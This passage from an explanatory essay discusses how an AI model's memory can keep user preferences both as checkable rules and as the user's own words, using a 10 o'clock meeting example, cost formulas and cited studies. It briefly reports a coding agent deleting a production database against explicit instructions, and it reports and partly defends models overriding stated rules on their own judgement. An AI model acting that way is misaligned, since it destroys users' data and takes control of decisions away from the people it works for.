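The repeated reading takes time. In one benchmark, the writer read a median of 7,125 tokens per request and wrote 443. Processing 5,000 requests took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 17 seconds each. The agent then read a median of 515 tokens instead of 31,855. The writer's input is also limited in length, so in that benchmark it received only the beginning of each history. When the researchers cut its input to 5,000 tokens or fewer, accuracy fell by about 14 to 17 percentage points. A preference outside the selected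 part of the log has no effect, even though the system still has the user's exact words.

Rebuilding the rule also means that a user can't approve it once and rely on it later. Zhou and colleagues' more moderate system keeps its rules from one task to the next, along with the feedback that led to them, and requires support from the user's own words for every change. If a proposed change lacks that support, the system sends it back once for revision and discards it if it still lacks support.

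Lu and colleagues also ran one of the more direct comparisons of fields with plain text. They trained a second writer on the same examples but removed the evidence, scope and status fields, so it produced plain bullet points. The fields raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 points with one agent and 1.9 with another. On tasks that required tools, the fields made no significant difference for one agent, while the other succeeded in all four attempts on 17% of tasks with plain text and 13% with fields. The fields gave a small benefit at best. Both writers produced a model's wording rather than the user's.

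The fields did preserve one distinction that plain text lost. In ten constructed conversations where a user withdrew a preference, the writer with fields marked the withdrawal every time, and the plain-text writer never did. But the agents that read the marked records still answered correctly in only one or two of the ten cases. Code could remove withdrawn preferences before the agent sees them, although an agent sometimes needs to know which subject to avoid.

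### A rule with the words as commentary

A system can also treat the rule as authoritative and keep the words to help a reader apply it or a person check it. LangMem, a memory library from the software company LangChain, can store records of this kind. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, each LangMem record had a kind, a content field and an evidence field. The 10 o'clock preference might look like this:

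```
kind:      preference
content:   decline meetings before 10:00 unless urgent for a client
evidence:  "No meetings before 10, please, unless it's urgent for a client."
```

The evidence field cites the context that supports the content but doesn't necessarily quote it, so a developer who wants a verbatim record has to ask for the exact words.

When a rule required something, the model followed it in 80% of scenarios with LangMem and 35% with BRIDGE. For rules that banned something, the figures were 90% and 55%. Liu and colleagues attribute LangMem's advantage to each rule having its own record instead of being one remark in a long passage. The advantage disappeared when they surrounded the rule with conversation about similar topics, with the two systems scoring 43% and 44%.

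LangMem also did worse when the user had shown a rule only by example. In one test, the history contained four incidents that a user had handled with the same steps. When asked how to handle a fifth, the model gave 55% of the steps with LangMem and 88% with BRIDGE. A citation to an incident doesn't preserve how the user handled it. A user might always schedule difficult conversations at the end of the day without ever saying so, and a record of her statements would miss the habit.

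Quotations can also help a system catch its own errors. For *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) extracted preferences from real conversations to test whether memory makes an assistant's answers less varied. The extracting model had to quote the user messages behind each preference it described. A model from a different family then compared each description with the dialogue, because a description can misstate the user even with a quotation beside it. The researchers discarded descriptions that got the facts wrong or stated the preference more broadly than the user had. A similar check might catch the change from "for a client" to "the organiser is a client".

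### A strict core with text for the rest

The remaining design splits the preference itself. Code handles the cases that are clear, and a model reads the sentence for everything else.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, distinguishes how precisely a policy is defined from how firmly a system enforces it. In content moderation, a list of forbidden words is precise, and code can block them every time. "Prevent hateful speech" is much less precise, so a trained model has to judge what counts as hateful and may get it wrong. Baracaldo considers both methods adequate and says some applications should use them together.

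She criticizes developers who put a precise rule in a prompt and hope the model obeys, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a production database after being clearly told not to change anything. Ordinary access controls would have prevented this by denying the agent permission to delete the data.

For the 10 o'clock preference, the division might be:

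- Code accepts a video call between 10:00 and 17:00 in the user's local time if she is free.
- Code declines a meeting before 10:00 if the organiser has marked her attendance as optional.
- A model reads her sentence for every other request.

This resembles Hart's distinction between a rule's core and its penumbra, so Fuller's objection that even clear cases can go wrong also applies. The code accepts only video calls because a 10:00 meeting across town might take up her whole morning. The core should include only cases where every plausible reason for the preference leads to the same answer. A developer can start with a small core and extend it after seeing which of the model's decisions the user never corrects.

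### How to test a check before using it

Somebody has to decide which preferences are precise enough for code. In the system by Zhou and colleagues, a component called the compiler makes this choice for each learned rule. The table matches its four options, introduced earlier, with invented scheduling preferences:

| How the system uses the rule | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| code checks it | it applies everywhere, has no conditions or exceptions, and is directly computable | "Keep every reply under 80 words." |
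| a language model checks it | it needs interpretation, and a check passes validation | "No meetings before 10, unless it's urgent for a client." |
| the agent sees it, but nothing checks it | it is clear, but no reliable check exists | "Don't book calls while I'm driving." |
| inactive | its meaning is unclear | "Go easy on Mondays." |

The compiler is stricter than the core-and-text design above. If a preference has even one exception, a model checks the whole preference, rather than code checking part of it and a model the rest. This avoids the risk of code enforcing half a preference, but a model then has to check even the most obvious violation of the 10 o'clock rule.

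Before the system uses a check, the compiler has to show that it works:

1. The compiler writes a specification of when the rule applies, what evidence the check needs, and what counts as following or violating the rule. It may not simplify the rule to make it easier to check.
2. It writes between three and nine test cases with the expected answers. These must include cases that follow the rule, cases that violate it, and at least one where it doesn't apply.
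3. A separate model call receives the rule, the specification and the cases, but not the expected answers or the compiler's reasoning. It judges whether the specification keeps the rule's meaning and labels the cases itself. Any disagreement with the compiler's answers means rejection.
4. The system runs the check on every case, and every result must match.

After a rejection, the compiler can use the feedback to try again, for up to three rounds. If it still fails, the rule stays inactive when its meaning is unclear; otherwise, the agent sees the rule without a check. The system reconsiders such rules during the next two updates of its rule library and once more at the end of training.

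For the 10 o'clock preference, the cases might include declining a 9:00 team meeting, accepting a 9:00 sales pitch, and booking a call at 14:00. The test would probably reveal a check that ignored the exception for clients. It would be less likely to reveal one based only on the organiser, unless the compiler wrote a case in which a colleague organises a meeting on a client's behalf. The cases would probably not include the school's call.

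The separate model call also judges whether the check matches the rule, but not whether the rule matches what the user said. If the rule already contained the mistaken condition "the organiser is a client", a check that repeated it could pass. A developer who has kept the user's sentence could include it in this call and ask the model to compare the sentence, the rule and the check.

The system also guards against misfires by letting the agent appeal a reported violation once before delivering its work. The agent must provide evidence that the judgement was wrong, and another model call then upholds or overturns that judgement. A successful appeal applies only to that piece of work and leaves the stored rule unchanged, so the agent can't use it to create a permanent exception that the user never gave.

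### What the hybrid costs

The cost model from the previous section can show when a hybrid is worth the trouble. Suppose code applies the four-line rule to every request except those that a flag marks as unusual. For flagged requests, a language model reads the user's sentence and decides. The expected cost is:

hybrid cost = K + N·(1 − q)·a·c + N·q·[(1 − h)·R + h·ε·D]

The symbols K, N, q, R and D keep their earlier meanings and values: 20 units to write the rule, 200 uses, 3% unforeseen cases, a loss of 10 per misfire and a loss of 4 per misreading. The new ones are:

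| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | share of ordinary cases that the flag marks by mistake | 0.05 |
| c | cost of each such false flag | 0.5 |
| h | share of unforeseen cases that the flag catches | 0.70 |
| ε | share of caught cases that the model gets wrong | 0.20 |

False flags on the 194 ordinary cases together add 4.85 units. The flag misses an average of 1.8 of the six unforeseen cases, which adds 18. The model decides the other 4.2 and gets 0.84 of them wrong, which adds 3.36. With the 20 units for writing the rule, the total is 46.2, compared with 80 for the rule alone and 64 for the text alone.

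The result depends heavily on how many of the unforeseen cases the flag catches. If it catches only 20%, the hybrid loses 73.8 units and the text alone is better. The hybrid beats the text once the flag catches more than about 38%. It beats the rule alone above about 9%, because false flags do so little harm. If a wrong decision on a caught case loses 10 units instead of 4, the hybrid loses 51.3 units, and the flag needs to catch about 43% for the hybrid to beat the text.

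If the flag catches 70% of the unforeseen cases, the text becomes the better option once the flag also marks more than about 23% of ordinary requests by mistake. Flagging every new organiser could easily exceed that rate in a job with many outside contacts. A false flag would also count for more than 0.5 if it sent the user a question instead of calling a model.

Most of the hybrid's advantage over text alone comes from ordinary cases. When a model reads the sentence every time, it makes 16 mistakes in 200 uses, and about 15 of them are on requests that the rule would have handled correctly. Better models would reduce this advantage, and text alone would be the better choice if the overall error rate fell from 8% to below about 5.8%. With these values, writing the rule is worth the effort only after about 106 uses, so the user's sentence is enough for a preference that will apply ten times.

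These numbers are invented, so a developer would have to estimate h for a real flag. Code can flag a change of time zone or an unfamiliar organiser. A model can read the invitation and check whether it mentions anything the rule leaves out, which is a narrower task than deciding whether to accept it. The flag has to examine requests the rule would let through as well as those it would decline, or it will miss the 23:00 call in Tokyo.

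If the user complains only about the misfires she notices, counting how many of her complaints the flag had caught would overestimate how well it catches misfires. Showing her a small random sample of unflagged decisions would give a fairer estimate.

### When the two forms disagree

Hospitals have kept fields and free text side by side for years. An electronic prescription typically has fields for the drug, dose and frequency, and a space for free-text instructions. In "An Unintended Consequence of Electronic Prescriptions" (2010), Matvey Palchuk and colleagues reviewed 2,914 prescriptions that contained free text and found that the text contradicted the fields in 16.1% of them. For example, the fields might specify one tablet a day while the text says two.

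Palchuk and colleagues judged that 83.8% of the contradictions could have harmed the patient, and that 16.8% could have led to a hospital admission or death. These figures are judgements of possible harm, not counts of patients harmed. The sample also left out prescriptions without free text, which can't contain this kind of contradiction. Still, trained prescribers wrote both parts of these prescriptions, often for serious purposes, and the two parts didn't match in about one in six.

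In an assistant's memory, a model writes the fields from the user's words, so the two may disagree from the start or after a later change. Suppose the user says, "Make that 9 from now on," and the system changes the field to 9:00 but keeps only her original sentence. Code will then accept a 9:30 meeting, but a model reading the sentence will decline it. In the hybrid design, whether the system accepts the meeting would depend on whether the flag marked the request.

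The record can prevent this by keeping every remark and linking each field to the one that supports it:

```
condition:  the meeting starts before 09:00        from remark 2
exception:  the matter is urgent for a client      from remark 1
time zone:  wherever the user is                   inferred

remark 1, 3 March:  "No meetings before 10, please, unless it's urgent for a client."
remark 2, 12 May:   "Make that 9 from now on."
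```

A reader can now see that the second remark replaced the time but not the exception. The word "inferred" marks the part the user never said.

The *Ricardian contract*, a method from finance, keeps the two forms together. Ian Grigg, a financial cryptographer, developed it in the 1990s for issuing assets such as bonds over the internet. It is a single document that people can read as a contract and programs can read as data. The issuer signs it, and a hash, a short code computed from the document's contents, identifies it. Every transaction includes the hash, so nobody can change the terms later without changing the hash. Some later systems use the same technique to link a smart contract's code to a separate legal text.

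A preference record could store a hash of the user's remarks alongside the rule. If she added or edited a remark, the hash would no longer match, and the system would flag the rule for review. But a matching hash shows only that the remarks haven't changed since the rule was written, not that the rule interprets them correctly. Contracts in two languages often name the version that controls in a dispute, and a hybrid record likewise needs to specify whether the rule or the remarks control when they conflict.

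### Whether a reason leads the model astray

Keeping the user's reason for a preference as commentary could help a model with cases the rule doesn't cover, but it may not make the model follow the rule more often. In a test reported in *Decision Context*, researchers added a one-sentence justification to each of their rules, and compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model they tried. They explain that a model given a reason evaluates the instruction and sometimes decides to override it, so the paper advises developers not to try to persuade the model.

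However, an override can be right. Suppose the assistant knows the user keeps her mornings free to write. It could reasonably accept a 9:40 call on a day when she will be on a train without her laptop, but it would be wrong to accept the same call on a normal day because ten minutes seems too short to disturb her.

*Decision Context* doesn't report how many overrides there were or how many were mistakes. At least some were probably mistakes, because its scenarios include cases where a rule should not apply, and useful overrides there would have raised the score. But the system already scored 95% with bare rules, so good overrides could have added at most five points, while bad ones could have lowered the score by far more. The researchers also wrote the scoring criteria in advance, so the scores couldn't show how much a reason helps with a case nobody foresaw.

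DiSorbo and colleagues' fine-tuning results, in which explanations brought GPT-4o closer to people's judgement, come from scenarios built around possible exceptions. The two findings are compatible if reasons help mainly where exceptions are common. Write u for the share of cases that deserve an exception. Suppose that adding a reason raises the share of deserved exceptions the model makes by r, and the share of undeserved ones by w. With V and W for the losses from a wrong refusal and a wrong exception, as before, the reason helps if:

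u·r·V > (1 − u)·w·W

For the 10 o'clock preference, V was 10 and W was 4. If 3% of all cases deserve an exception, r has to be about 13 times as large as w for the reason to help. A reason that produced even a few unwarranted exceptions would then do more harm than good.

The balance is different for flagged requests. In the hybrid example, the flag marks about 14 cases, and the rule would get 4.2 of them wrong. If all of those deserve an exception, u is about 30%, and r only has to be slightly smaller than w for adding the reason to break even. This suggests giving the model the bare rule for ordinary requests and adding the user's reason only when a request is flagged as unusual.

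A test could measure r and w directly by giving the same model the rule with and without the reason, on requests the user had judged. It would count right and wrong exceptions separately, because a single compliance score would not distinguish them. The test would also need to compare reasons in the user's own words with reasons a model had written for her, because an invented reason could mislead the assistant about when to make an exception.

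### Which form controls, and when to ask

A hybrid record could follow these rules when the forms point in different directions:

| Situation | What the assistant follows |
|---|---|
| the user stated or confirmed the field, and the request is ordinary | the field |
| a model inferred the field, and her words point the other way | her words |
| the request is unusual in a way the rule doesn't cover | her words, and her reason if she gave one |
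| she has said or entered something newer | the newer statement, in whichever form |
| the preference is a hard constraint, and its meaning is in doubt | the reading that does less harm if it is wrong, until she answers |

If the user opens a settings page and changes the limit field to 8:30, that edit is her newest statement of the preference, and it is as direct as her original sentence. The original sentence then explains where the limit came from but no longer determines the time. It may still determine the exception, which she didn't change.

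The assistant can resolve many disagreements between the rule and the original words without asking the user. In the example of the colleague whose client's website is down, the two conflict only because the model inferred the rule's condition about the organiser. The assistant therefore follows the user's words and accepts the request. It can tell her afterwards what it did and propose correcting the field, so that code handles the next such request properly.

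The assistant should ask only when the two readings lead to different actions in the current case and it can't tell from her words which is right. For example, if a client wants to sign a contract by noon, the assistant can't tell from the record whether she would call that urgent. Even then, asking is worth her time only within the range of probabilities worked out earlier. The assistant should mention both forms in its question so she can see why it is unsure: "You said 'urgent for a client'. Does a contract deadline at noon count?"

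If she doesn't answer in time, the assistant can choose something easy to undo, such as marking the meeting as tentative or telling the client that she will confirm by nine. When no such option exists, as when ordering a meal for someone with an allergy, the assistant should keep to the safer reading.

The system should add her exact answer to the remarks, and revise the field only if the answer contains something definite to test. If she says "this one, yes", her answer covers only that meeting, so the rule should stay as it was.

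A request to forget a preference also has to apply to both the rule and the original words. If the system deletes the rule but leaves the user's sentence in a log, rebuilding the rules later could bring the preference back. Lu and colleagues address this by recording the request to forget as a separate belief, which keeps a trace of the subject in memory. A user who only wants the assistant to stop following a preference may not mind that. If she wants the information gone, the system must also delete her original remarks and any summaries or quotations made from them.
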